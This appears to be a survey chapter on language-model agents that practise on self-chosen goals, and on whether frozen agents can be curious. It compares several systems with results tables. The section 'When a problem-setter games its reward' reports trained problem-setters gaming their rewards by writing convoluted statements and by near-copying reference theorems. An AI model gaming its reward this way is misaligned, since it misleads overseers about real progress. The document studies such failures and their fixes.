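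In session 78, the explorer asked the solver to assign the user to every unfinished, unassigned task in the user's shared to-do projects. The solver did this three times without a mistake, so the explorer made the request harder by dropping the word "unassigned". On its next attempt, the solver spent 21 turns guessing how to call the assignment function, and failed. The extractor wrote down the correct call. The solver then failed again because it had opened only one project and assigned 12 tasks. Under the revised rule, it had to look for projects with several collaborators and check every one before finishing. It then found both shared projects and assigned 27 tasks, and after two more successes the system kept the rule.

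Three successes in a row are weaker evidence that a rule helps than they may seem, because the solver could often do the errands without it. Edy and colleagues later had the solver repeat 81 of its practice errands with and without the rule it had earned on each. It succeeded 77.0% of the time with the rules and 66.7% without them, a gain of 10.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 18.5).

Suppose a rule is useless and the solver has a two-thirds chance of success on every attempt. Its chance of three successes in a row is (2/3)³, or about 30%. After its first failure, it gets up to seven chances at such a streak before its eighth failure, so the chance that the system keeps the useless rule is 1 − 0.70⁷, or about 91%. If the solver's chance of success is only 30%, the chance of keeping the rule drops to about 17%. The test is therefore strict only for errands the solver would usually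 fail.

### What practice adds

After the last session, a model merges the accepted rules into one file. The agent reads the whole file at the start of each assigned task.

Edy and colleagues compare Daedalus with an earlier system, Preping (Choi, Park and colleagues, *PREPING*, 2026), which also practises on tasks it invents but has a different filter. Preping's validator mainly checks whether the task was possible in that environment, and lessons from possible tasks can enter the memory without any test of whether they help. The table shows average success rates on assigned tasks, including customer service for a shop and business workflows.

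| | No memory | Preping | Daedalus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 44.3% | 56.0% | 60.2% |
| Retail customer service (τ²-bench) | 57.5% | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.7% | 34.9% | 36.0% |

Practice also made the agent more consistent. The share of AppWorld tasks it solved in all five runs rose from 14.9% to 32.1%. Extra computing at test time doesn't explain the gain, since a full run of the AppWorld test cost about $3.20 with or without the rules. The practice cost about $110.

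The gain on AutomationBench is small enough to be due to chance, because the two averages have standard errors of 3.2 and 1.5 points. The researchers also built only one memory per benchmark, so their error estimates don't measure how much the results would vary if the system practised again from scratch.

To find out where the gain on AppWorld came from, Edy and colleagues built the system up in stages. Rules drawn from exploration alone, with no tasks to attempt, lowered the success rate from 44.3% to 35.7% after one long session and to 38.7% after many shorter ones. When the explorer set tasks and the rules came from the solver's attempts, the rate rose to 54.5%. Keeping only rules that had passed the test of three successes raised it to 59.0%, though that increase is only about 1.4 standard errors.

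Choi and colleagues found that exploration could help a little. In their AppWorld tests, which used a different model and included a harder set of tasks, memory from free exploration raised the average score from 53.1% to about 55%. On a benchmark of calling software functions, the score rose from 33.8% to 46.1%. Practising on self-made tasks worked better on both, with scores of 70.2% and 53.1%. So in both studies, an agent learned more from its experience when it had been pursuing a definite goal.

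The filter matters too. When Choi and colleagues let Preping store lessons from every task it invented, including impossible ones, its success rate on the standard AppWorld tasks was 47.8%, compared with 69.6% without any memory. Adding the validator raised the rate to 78.2%.

Real tasks don't guarantee useful memory either. Edy and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which draws lessons from single attempts at the benchmark's own tasks and doesn't check whether the lessons help. It raised success by 3.7 points on AppWorld and 6.5 on the retail test, but on AutomationBench the agent's score fell from 31.7% to 19.1%. With another method, ACE, it fell to 26.3%. The researchers ran their own versions of both methods, and the comparison doesn't show which part of either one lowered the score.

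### Whose skill is it?

Rules in a file can be given to another model. Edy and colleagues had models from three companies practise on AppWorld, then gave each resulting set of rules to all three solvers. The table shows each solver's success rate without rules and the points it gained from each set.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 44.3% | 44.8% | 80.6% |
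| Rules from GPT models | +15.9 | +16.1 | +8.3 |
| Rules from Qwen models | +16.8 | +29.3 | +4.9 |
| Rules from DeepSeek models | +11.4 | +14.5 | +3.0 |

GPT-5.4-mini gained about as much from Qwen's practice as from its own, and DeepSeek gained more from the other models' practice than from its own, though it had less room to improve. Qwen, however, gained nearly twice as much from its own rules as from any other model's. So some rules probably correct mistakes that a particular model tends to make, while many describe how the apps work.

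This makes it harder to call the skill the practising model's own, because a model that never practised can read the file and improve just as much. The robot arm's skills can also be transferred by copying its weights, but that copies the entire policy. A file of rules supplies only part of the policy. Like a manual, it is useful only to a reader who can already do most of the job. The skill therefore belongs to the agent system, and giving the file to another model creates a new system with part of that skill.

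The solver also had help from a larger model during practice. In the main AppWorld experiment, GPT-5.4-mini attempted the errands, but the larger GPT-5.4 invented them, judged the attempts and wrote the rules. When GPT-5.4-mini did all of these jobs, the gain fell from 15.9 points to 6.9, so more than half of the original gain seems to have depended on the larger model.

The agent also stops adding rules to the file when practice ends and only applies them during assigned work, much like the robot arm during testing. This is a design choice. When Choi and colleagues let one version of their agent keep updating its memory during assigned tasks, its AppWorld average rose from 70.2% to 76.3%.

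More practice doesn't always help, though. In Daedalus, the agent made more than half of its ninety-session improvement in the first five sessions. After 140 sessions, its success rate had dropped from 60.2% to 53.7%, partly because merging more rules distorted some of them. For example, a rule about going through every matching list lost some of its scope, and the solver began to read only the first page of a user's playlists or friends. Unlike the robot arm, Daedalus doesn't check whether what it learned earlier still works.

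### One direction of the link

Self-made practice restores one direction of the classic link, from goals to learning. The tasks an agent attempts determine what it can store, and what it stores can make it better at new tasks. Voyager's results with random tasks and the poor results from exploration alone suggest that the choice of goals matters a lot, even though the weights never change.

The other half of the link, in which learning shapes goals, is only partly restored. In Daedalus, the solver begins each session without the rules from earlier ones, so the explorer matches tasks to an ability that doesn't grow during practice. The explorer does improve, because it receives guidelines about what made earlier tasks too easy or too hard. Preping's solver practises with the memory it has built so far, but its proposer looks mainly for feasible tasks and neglected tools. Voyager comes closest,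 since its list of completed and failed tasks changes as the agent improves and affects what it proposes next. None of the three measures learning progress, and a system can propose a task of suitable difficulty without choosing it in order to learn.

Daedalus and Preping also practise for work that someone else will assign. Daedalus instructs the surveying model to favour the areas real people would use most, and the explorer to write requests a person would make. The resulting errands resemble assigned work so closely that when Edy and colleagues ranked nine models on them, 34 of the 36 pairs of models came out in the same order as on the official AppWorld test. The agent system generates and pursues these goals, but its designers chose the purpose of the practice.

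## Can a frozen agent choose goals by what it would learn from them?

The robot arm chose what to practise by its learning progress, which neither Voyager nor Daedalus measures. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that very few language-model agents choose their actions by what they expect to learn, and that researchers should stop calling the rest curious. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the paper, proposed some of the first curiosity rewards for artificial agents in 1991.

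### Trying things and improving a model

A frozen language model turns its context into a probability distribution over the next piece of text. Raising the temperature, or generating many answers and keeping the best, changes how a program samples from that distribution. Acting in an environment or retrieving documents changes the context. Amayuelas and colleagues call both kinds of change interaction-level exploration. They contrast it with model-level adaptation, in which the agent improves some structure that predicts how its environment will respond. This doesn't require changing the language model's weights, because the structure could be a separate network, a memory or a list of written hypotheses.

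Their example is an agent investigating a new material. One version of the agent comes up with varied hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its context. The other keeps several rival hypotheses, works out what each predicts for the experiments it could run, and runs the most informative experiment. It then revises the hypotheses and uses them to pick the next experiment. Both versions interact with the world and may have a memory, but only the second counts as curious.

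The researchers set out five requirements, and suggest a test of behaviour for all but the last.

| Requirement | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before an action and score it against the result |
| Update from interaction | Its predictions improve during an episode because of what it has just observed | After a set of observations, its error on unseen cases falls more than that of an agent that didn't get them |
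| Act to learn | It chooses actions partly by where it expects its predictions to improve | Among about equally useful actions, it prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so when experimenters remove the curiosity signal |
| Retain the improvement | The improvement outlasts the context | Its accuracy survives clearing the context, but not clearing the context and the stored memory together |
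| Choose what to investigate | The agent decides for itself what is worth predicting | None |

The last of the five requirements, choosing what to investigate, matters only for open-ended curiosity. An agent that meets the other four is curious about a subject that someone else chose. The researchers know of no system that meets all five.

The requirement to predict the environment excludes some methods that are called curiosity. One of them rewards a language model for answers to which it assigns low probability. This encourages varied answers, but a model can produce them without learning anything about the environment.

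The island experiment came close to the test of retention. Some agents kept their notes through a context reset, while others started with blank files. But the researchers measured success at goals such as building towers, so the results don't show whether the notes also made the agents' predictions more accurate.

### What Reflexion and Voyager lack

The agent system Reflexion stores written reflections on its failures and reads them before later attempts. Voyager stores programs that worked. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that both systems update their memories during interaction and that retrieved memories change their behaviour. They object that neither system has a component that predicts the environment's responses and scores those predictions. Neither therefore has a measure of predictive error that could steer its next action. A retrieved program can help Voyager craft a tool, but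 it doesn't direct the agent towards whatever it understands least.

They think a system that stored predictions in memory and used them to pick its next action could meet the requirements. But they expect it to reach a limit eventually, because memory can only affect a frozen model through a context of limited size.

The verdict on Voyager may be too firm. Amayuelas and colleagues separate explicit systems, whose parts anyone can inspect, from implicit ones, where the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network. For an implicit system, they recommend concluding only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. They treat Voyager as explicit, but GPT-4 proposes each of its tasks, and the design doesn't reveal how GPT-4 chooses them. It might favour tasks that would teach the agent more. By their own rule, the verdict on that part of the system should be "not demonstrated" until someone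 runs the tests.

Amayuelas and colleagues also answer an objection based on in-context learning. Observations that build up in the context often make a frozen model's predictions about its environment more accurate. They grant that this can meet the requirements to predict the environment and to update from interaction. But in-context learning doesn't make a model choose the action that would improve its predictions most, and the improvement disappears once the observations drop out of the context. They add that different prompting or sampling can't fix either problem.

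They are right that prompting can't make a model retain what it learns, since no prompt can preserve a context after it ends. But prompting may be able to make a model act in order to learn. The curious investigator of the new material could be a frozen model instructed to write down rival hypotheses, predict each experiment's result under each hypothesis, and run the experiment that best distinguishes them. If it also saved its hypotheses to a file, it would seem to meet every requirement except choosing what to investigate.

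Agent 1 on the island did much of this without such instructions. When a throw went higher than the agent expected, it guessed why and chose another throw to test the guess. That is only one episode, and nobody has measured whether such agents generally prefer informative actions. In the potion game that Molinaro and colleagues used, GPT-5 kept choosing a potion after there was nothing more to learn from it. So frozen models can act to learn, at least occasionally, but not reliably.

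### Surprise, noise and information gain

A designer could instead reward an agent explicitly for learning. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) ask whether a frozen model can supply that reward. They pretrain a sequence model to predict what happens next in many environments and then freeze it. A separate policy chooses the actions, and its rewards are computed from the frozen model's predictions. This would be faster than the usual way of measuring learning progress, which is to retrain a model during each run and see whether its predictions improve, because an in-context learner only has to read the new observation.

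The ideal reward in this work is information gain, the amount that an observation is expected to reveal about how the environment works. Write *M* for the environment's hidden mechanism, *h* for everything the agent has seen and done so far, and *s* for the next observation. Then

*I*(*s*; *M* | *h*) = *H*(*s* | *h*) − *H*(*s* | *h*, *M*)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, here in bits. *H*(*s* | *h*) is the uncertainty about the next observation given the history. *H*(*s* | *h*, *M*) is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent also knew the mechanism. The difference is the part that comes from not knowing how things work, and so the part that learning can remove.

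Information gain is hard to calculate because the agent must track every mechanism the environment might have. A much simpler reward is surprise, −log *p*(*s* | *h*), which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability. On average, surprise equals *H*(*s* | *h*), which is information gain plus the noise that would remain even if the agent knew the mechanism.

Maximizing surprise leads to the noisy-television problem. Suppose an agent can watch a television that shows one of eight pictures at random, or open a box that always contains the same ball, which is either red or blue. The agent already knows that the pictures are random. Every look at the television gives 3 bits of surprise, while the box gives 1 bit the first time and nothing after that. An agent that maximizes surprise will therefore watch television forever. An agent that maximizes information gain will open the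 box, because the first look inside provides 1 bit of information and the television provides none.

Elmoznino and colleagues propose a reward that avoids this mistake. It compares how well the model predicts all later observations when it has seen *s* and when *s* is masked:

*r* = Σ [log *p*(later observation | record with *s*) − log *p*(later observation | record without *s*)]

A random picture doesn't help to predict anything that follows, so it earns nothing.

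But the agent can also earn this reward for observations that teach it nothing about how its environment works. For example, an agent may already know that a lamp has a 25% chance of switching between on and off each second. It has nothing left to learn about the mechanism, so the information gain is zero. Still, seeing the lamp now helps the agent predict its state a second later. If the agent looks now, its uncertainty about that later state is 0.81 bits. If it last looked a second ago and skips this look, the lamp has a 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%, chance of differing from its last known state, and the uncertainty is 0.95 bits. The reward for looking is the difference, about 0.14 bits.

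### No formula works everywhere

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that every reward of this type has some such flaw. Take any formula *r* that uses a finite number of the frozen model's predictions. There is always an environment in which

𝔼[*r* | *h*] ≠ *I*(*s*; *M* | *h*)

for some history, where 𝔼 means the average. The reward is then biased, because it pays too much or too little on average. The theorem concerns environments that are partly random and in which what happens next depends on the current state. It assumes that the model's predictions are as good as they can possibly be, so a better model wouldn't help.

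The proof uses a two-state system much like the lamp. Suppose every lamp from factory A has a 25% chance of switching each second. At factory B, half the lamps have a 5% chance and the other half 45%. Someone who knows which factory a lamp came from, but not its type, will predict a 25% chance of a switch in the first second for either factory. A reward that uses only this prediction therefore has the same average for both factories.

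The information gain is different, though. There is nothing to find out about a lamp from factory A. For a lamp from factory B, the first second is a clue to its type, worth

*H*(0.25) − ½[*H*(0.05) + *H*(0.45)] ≈ 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17 bits

A reward computed over a longer stretch of observations could distinguish these two factories. But the probability of any sequence of *Q* observations depends only on the first *Q* − 1 moments of the switching rates, meaning their average, the average of their squares, and so on. Because entropy isn't a polynomial, for any *Q* there are two factories that share all of these moments but differ in information gain. So every finite formula gives the same result for some pair of environments that differ in how much an agent can learn from them.

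The theorem rules out only a single formula that is exactly right in every environment, so a designer who knows the environment may do better. At factory A, for example, a reward that is always zero is exactly right. A biased reward may also lead to useful exploration. Elmoznino and colleagues ran no experiments in environments of this kind, so it is unknown how much the bias matters in practice.

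### When actions don't change the state

The outlook is better when a result depends on the action and the hidden mechanism but not on the current state. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, for instance, the feedback on a guess depends only on the guess and the secret code. The lamp problem then disappears, because one observation can help to predict another only by revealing something about the mechanism. The masking reward becomes

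𝔼[*r* | *h*] = *I*(*s*; *M* | *h*) − *I*(*s*; *M* | *h*, later observations)

The subtracted term is the information *s* would still give someone who had already seen everything that came later. It shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer, so the reward approaches the true information gain.

In these settings, the program can also compute a version of classic learning progress by estimating how much better the model would predict the same result if the agent repeated the action. This measure overestimates information gain, while the masking reward underestimates it.

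The researchers tested these rewards on three tasks: mapping an unknown function from noisy measurements, playing Mastermind, and working out how potions transform stones in the game Alchemy. Without noise, policies trained to seek surprise did well at both games. The researchers then added noise. In Mastermind, for example, they chose one colour per game that scrambled the feedback. In all three noisy tasks, the surprise-seeking policies did worse than choosing at random, while policies trained with the masking reward or with learning progress still did well.

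The potion game in Molinaro and colleagues' study has the same structure, since the result of an attempt depends only on the potion and the ingredients. An agent whose surroundings reset between attempts may also come close to that structure, if a whole attempt counts as a single action. The model would then have to predict the outcome of an entire attempt at a goal, which is much harder than predicting the feedback on one guess.

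Only the predictor was frozen in these experiments. Reinforcement learning trained the policies to follow the reward. The results therefore show that a frozen model can supply a curiosity signal, but not that a frozen agent would act on one unprompted. The predictors were transformers trained for each task. Large language models are often poorly calibrated, according to Elmoznino and colleagues, so predictions from these models may be a less reliable basis for such a reward.

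### Written theories of a small world

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Amayuelas and colleagues consider an example of the first four requirements. The system explores a text game in which water makes a seed grow into a plant, a small baby herbivore needs one plant to grow, and a large one needs two.

The system has three parts. The Statistician, a frozen language model, reads a list of written hypotheses and estimates how probable each observed result was. The Scientist, another copy of the same model, reads recent observations, including those the hypotheses predicted worst, and proposes a new list. The program keeps the new list if it makes the observations more probable, and sometimes if it makes them slightly less probable. The Experimenter then chooses actions in the game and earns a reward for results that the current hypotheses predict badly.

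Levy and colleagues compared this reward with two kinds of learning progress. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect prediction throughout, and 0 means the hypotheses didn't help.

| How the Experimenter acts | Growing plants | Growing small herbivores | Growing large herbivores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Seeks results that are predicted badly | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
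| Seeks learning progress, measured on single results | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Seeks learning progress, averaged over time and by type of result | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Follows a script that matches the test | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The basic learning-progress reward did worse than acting at random, although in theory it should be the safer choice. The reward is the absolute change in a result's log-probability between the old and new hypotheses, so it is zero unless the program has just accepted a new list of hypotheses. The acceptance rate started at about 20% and fell to about 2%. With almost no rewards to learn from, the Experimenter ended up acting at random and mostly walked between objects, and the Scientist then wrote hypotheses about walking.

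Averaging the reward over time and over types of result made it less sparse. But the researchers had to define the types by hand, and it was hard to choose how long a period to average over. When the period was too short, the Experimenter kept falling back into random behaviour, and when it was too long, the Experimenter kept earning rewards for old progress.

The robot arm had less trouble with learning progress, probably because training changed its policy a little at a time and it measured its success over hundreds of attempts. Written hypotheses, notes and skill files change rarely and in jumps, so a frozen agent that measured its progress after every attempt might often find none.

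Seeking bad predictions worked well partly because, in this game, more complicated results had longer descriptions, which the language model found less probable. The reward therefore led the Experimenter to the things most worth learning. Levy and colleagues don't expect this pattern to hold in more complex environments. In a noisy one, the Experimenter could keep seeking random outcomes that it can't learn to predict.

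The hypotheses were also less effective than training. Another test checked whether the model's three most probable options included the correct result. Without hypotheses, they never did for any kind of growth. With hypotheses from the Experimenter that sought bad predictions, they did 74% of the time for plants, 2% for small herbivores and 29% for large ones. Fine-tuning the same model on the same observations raised all three to 100%. When the researchers reworded the game's descriptions, the hypotheses no longer helped with growth, perhaps because many of them were examples copied from the game rather than general rules.

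WorldLLM only partly answers the question about frozen agents. Its language models are frozen, but its Experimenter, which decides what to do next, is a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning throughout the run. The Experimenter also seeks badly predicted results rather than setting itself goals with tests of success. Levy and colleagues suggest self-defined goals as a direction for later work.

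### Finding the answer and ignoring it

An agent that chooses goals by what it would learn has to notice when something unexpected is worth looking into. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by leaving complete solutions where agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench (programming tasks), they put the solution in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command that, according to its documentation, "returns the complete solution to this task".

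The agents usually saw the solution but often didn't use it. On Terminal-Bench, they saw it in 79–81% of runs and opened or ran it in 37–50%. On SWE-Bench, they used it in at most 17% of runs. The gap was widest in AppWorld, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw the documentation in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%.

The agents could use the solutions. When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to find and run the file on Terminal-Bench, it did so in 95% of runs. When they instead asked it, at the moment of discovery, whether anything it had seen might be relevant, the rate rose from 37% to 53%. More reasoning also raised the rate, from 11% at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest. Changing the temperature made almost no difference, which fits Amayuelas and colleagues' view that more varied sampling is not the same as curiosity.

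Agents used the planted solutions most often when the prompt told them to investigate every file they found. The same prompt also gave the best results on the original Terminal-Bench, which has no planted solutions, raising success from 40.0% to 44.5%. Investigating files therefore seems to help in ordinary work too. Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of fine-tuning to encourage this habit, but none worked.

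To check whether the agents took the solution for a trap or thought that using it would be cheating, the researchers had another model read what the agents wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use. It found no case of suspicion, and agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 5% of cases. Mostly the agents never mentioned the solution, or mentioned it and moved on. This doesn't entirely rule out a trained habit of leaving answer keys alone, since an agent could have one without writing about it. The agents' models are also well behind the strongest ones now available.

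Amayuelas and colleagues cite this study as evidence that agents with tools don't measurably improve their predictions from what they observe. But Engländer and colleagues measured whether agents used a file or a command, and didn't ask them to predict anything. The agents also had assigned tasks, which may have made them less likely to investigate anything else. An agent without a task might open the file out of interest, or read it and do nothing, as many agents did with the public-service records.

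### Does the agent have to predict the world?

On a strict reading, the robot arm fails the requirement to predict the environment, because it had no model of how cubes move, only a record of how often it succeeded. Yet its learning clearly shaped its choice of goals. Colas and colleagues tie the word "autotelic" to competence-based motivation, not to prediction. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* describes competence-based computational models that estimate the probability of reaching a goal and generate high motivation when that probability is low or rising. That estimate is also a prediction, but of the agent's own success, not of how the world works. So a model of the environment may be necessary for the kind of curiosity that Amayuelas and colleagues describe, but an autotelic agent can choose its goals without one.

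It is harder to decide whether adjusting the difficulty of tasks is enough. The usual reason for adjusting it is that goals of moderate difficulty maximize learning progress, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the same reason. The explorer that Edy and colleagues built into Daedalus is arguably acting to learn, because it revises errands that don't lead to a new rule.

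But a useless rule can pass Daedalus's test by chance, so an errand that depends on luck can look like a good lesson, much as a noisy television looks interesting to an agent that seeks surprise. Daedalus also relies mainly on running an errand to find out what it can teach, and doesn't compare possible errands by how much the solver would learn from each.

Adjusting difficulty is therefore best seen as a weak form of acting to learn. The choice of tasks responds to something like learning, but the measure is crude and chance easily distorts it. The method lacks a way to tell learning from luck, though that doesn't require a model of the world.

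An experimenter could adapt the test of whether an agent acts in order to learn for a system like Daedalus. The explorer would choose between two kinds of task that the solver initially completes equally often. Failures would be random in the first kind, while in the second they would come from a fact about the apps that the solver could record and reuse. If the explorer shifted towards the second kind, and stopped doing so when the experimenter hid the results of earlier attempts, it would be choosing tasks by what the solver learns from them.

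## What changes when the weights are trained on self-chosen goals?

In WorldLLM, the language models stayed frozen while a small network learned to choose actions throughout the run. In some other agents, a language model invents goals for a separate learner, while in others, training on self-chosen goals changes the language model's own weights. Such a model can keep what it learns without a file of notes, but its training usually ends before deployment.

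### A frozen model that invents the goals

In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) put an agent called LMA3 in a simulated, text-based kitchen. The agent has 25 actions per episode, such as opening cupboards, slicing potatoes and roasting apples. A frozen model, the version of GPT-3.5 then available as ChatGPT, handles its goals.

After each episode, the model reads the record and lists up to ten goals that the agent happened to achieve, such as "slice a yellow potato". This is the relabelling step of the classic loop, done in ordinary language. The model also acts as the success test, checking whether the agent reached its goal and whether the listed descriptions are accurate. After 4,000 episodes, the model also starts generating new goals. It is given the last episode and up to 60 goals the agent has already reached, and combines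 two to four of these into a larger one, such as a meal of fried potato and roasted apple on a dining chair.

The agent learns by updating a dictionary that pairs each goal with the shortest sequence of actions that has reached it. To pursue an invented goal, the agent chains the sequences for its parts and then tries random actions, favouring ones it has rarely used. Colas and colleagues chose this simple learner to limit the number of calls to ChatGPT, which still cost about $240 per run. The learner works because the kitchen is identical in every episode.

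In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 goal descriptions, some of which differ only in wording. The researchers had also listed 69 ordinary kitchen goals without showing them to the agent. They searched its dictionary using an exact test for each goal and found working sequences for 98% of them. The invented goals added only a little variety, and nearly all were recipes. Variety rose much more when the researchers replaced eleven simple examples in the relabelling prompt with more elaborate ones.

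The success test was also imperfect. In a sample of 100 episodes, the model missed 9% of true successes and counted 9% of failures as successes. Because the dictionary keeps the shortest sequence, a short sequence that the model wrongly counts as a success could replace a longer one that works.

LMA3 shows that a frozen model can be part of an agent that learns. ChatGPT's weights never changed, but the dictionary of goals grew, and those goals affected what ChatGPT proposed next. The agent didn't track its competence or learning progress, though the researchers suggest adding this tracking. *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* describes an agent that uses learning progress. A language model writes each goal as code for a reward function, and a separate agent practises the goals it is improving on.

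### Predicting progress on goals never tried

An agent with thousands of goals will try most of them rarely or never, so it can't measure its progress on each one. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to predict progress instead. The agent is a small language model with 248 million weights, and reinforcement learning changes those weights as the agent practises.

The agent acts in Little-Zoo, a text world where it can pick up objects and grow plants, herbivores and carnivores. Each goal combines an instruction with the set of objects in the scene, and most combinations are impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it must first grow a plant, which needs water. In the main experiment, the agent had 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and only 0.1%, or about 25, involved growing carnivores.

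To predict competence, a second copy of the language model reads the goal, and a small network turns the model's internal representation of it into a probability of success. Training fits this predictor to the results of recent episodes. The program also keeps older versions of the predictor, so it can estimate learning progress on any goal *g* as

*LP*(*g*) = |*C*now(*g*) − *C*earlier(*g*)|

where *C* is the predicted probability of success. Suppose the agent has never tried to grow a lion but has been getting better at growing other carnivores. Training the predictor on those results also changes its output for similar sentences, so its prediction for the lion might rise from 0.05 to 0.35. The estimated progress is 0.30, and the agent becomes more likely to try the lion. The predictor's own language model had to be trained for this to work well. With that model frozen, results were poor.

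Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random and with three other ways of tracking the agent's competence. Regularly retesting the agent on every goal would track competence well, but it took too much computation to use for choosing goals. A second method needed less computation but kept a separate record for each goal, so practice at one goal didn't update its estimates for the others. A third kept one record for each group of similar goals, but the researchers had to define the groups, including one for impossible goals.

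Over eight runs of 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without predefined goal groups to reach 90% success on every type of goal. The method with predefined groups learned faster. Both methods sometimes choose at random. MAGELLAN then picks any goal, and four out of five are impossible, while the other method first picks one of five groups, only one of which contains impossible goals.

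MAGELLAN also predicted success on goals absent from its training. Its average error was 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the predefined groups and 0.53 for separate records, where competence on any new goal is set to zero. Its error was higher for carnivores, at 0.30.

In MAGELLAN, goals and learning affect each other, and a language model's weights store the result. But the agent chooses its goals from a list the researchers supplied, whereas in LMA3, ChatGPT invented new ones. Gaven and colleagues also caution against extending their findings to real-world settings, because they tested only small models in a controlled text world.

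### One model sets problems and solves them

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model both to invent programming problems and to solve them. The model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a new program with an input. Python runs the program to find the output and checks that it gives the same result twice. The model then has to either predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python checks the answer, so each problem has a reliable test of success. The process can start from a single program that returns its input.

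Reinforcement learning then updates the same weights for both jobs. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If *s* is the solver's success rate over several attempts at a problem, the reward for inventing that problem is

*r* = 1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1, and *r* = 0 if *s* is 0 or 1

With eight attempts, a problem scores 0.875 if the solver gets it right once, 0.5 if it gets it right four times, and 0 if it always or never does. The formula therefore gives the highest scores to the hardest problems that the solver sometimes gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Like other rules that favour middling difficulty, it can also reward luck, because a yes-or-no problem that the solver can only guess will keep scoring about 0.5.

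A seven-billion-weight model that its developer had already specialized in programming improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics. Larger models gained more. The average gain across the two subjects was 5.7 points for a model with three billion weights, 10.2 for seven billion and 13.2 for fourteen billion.

These figures don't show how much the choice of problems contributed. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the experiment with the same seven-billion-weight model and added a version in which only the solver was rewarded. Some of the benchmarks were different, so the scores are not directly comparable with those above.

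| | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Reward for solving only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Absolute Zero's reward for inventing problems | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| CompassPlay's reward for inventing problems | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Most of the improvement came from solving self-made problems, and rewarding the model for difficult ones added little. The solving-only version was run only once, so its scores are uncertain.

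CompassPlay's reward is closer to learning progress. Training on a problem moves the model's weights in a direction called the gradient. CompassPlay computes this direction for the new problem and for a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems, and rewards the new problem for how closely the two directions agree (the cosine of the angle between them). If they agree, a small training step on the new problem should also make the model better at the reference problems. An earlier method, SOAR, measures such improvement directly by training a copy of the solver on the new problems and testing it, but this takes much more computation. However, people choose CompassPlay's reference problems, and so decide what the model's self-chosen exercises are for.

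### When a problem-setter games its reward

The weakness of rewarding difficulty is clearer in long runs. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. For each unsolved theorem, a second model wrote a simpler, related one for practice.

When this problem-setter's reward depended only on difficulty, it began to write long, convoluted statements. Over 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The solver could prove many of the new statements, so it had more to train on, but it proved fewer of the original theorems.

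Bailey and colleagues fixed this with a third model that scores each practice problem for relevance and clarity. A curve fitted to the results suggests that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with this model and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point difference is not much larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty in the fit. A problem-setter that was given neither the unsolved theorems nor a quality score did not help.

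The researchers also tried freezing the problem-setter. The solver still did better than with no practice problems, but it soon mastered the kinds of problem the frozen model tended to write and then had no useful problems left. Learning therefore depended on goals that kept changing as the solver improved. LMA3's frozen goal-setter faces a similar limit, although the growing list of goals in its prompt gives it some new material.

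CompassPlay reports a different way for a problem-setter to game its reward. In the paper's own theorem experiment, the reference was the proof of a theorem that the problem-setter could see. The problem-setter learned to copy that theorem, often changing only the names, and at one point 96% of its eligible problems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

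Other systems base new problems on the solver's mistakes or on agreement among its attempts. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes DiagEvo, which records recurring causes of error and writes new questions about them. It also describes Agent0, which treats the majority answer among the solver's attempts as correct. This removes the need for an answer key, but the solver may learn to repeat its own common mistakes.

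### Training an agent to look around first

Training can also teach an agent how to learn in places it hasn't seen. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, gave agents up to 100 steps to explore text worlds without a task. They scored each agent by the share of items on a hidden checklist that it discovered. The items included rooms, important objects and ways to use them.

Ordinary training on tasks made exploration worse. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, covered 28.5% of the checklist before this training and 18.8% afterwards. Ye and colleagues then added one exploration episode for every five task episodes, with the checklist score as its reward.

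| Qwen3-4B, success on tasks | Starts the task at once | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Trained on tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

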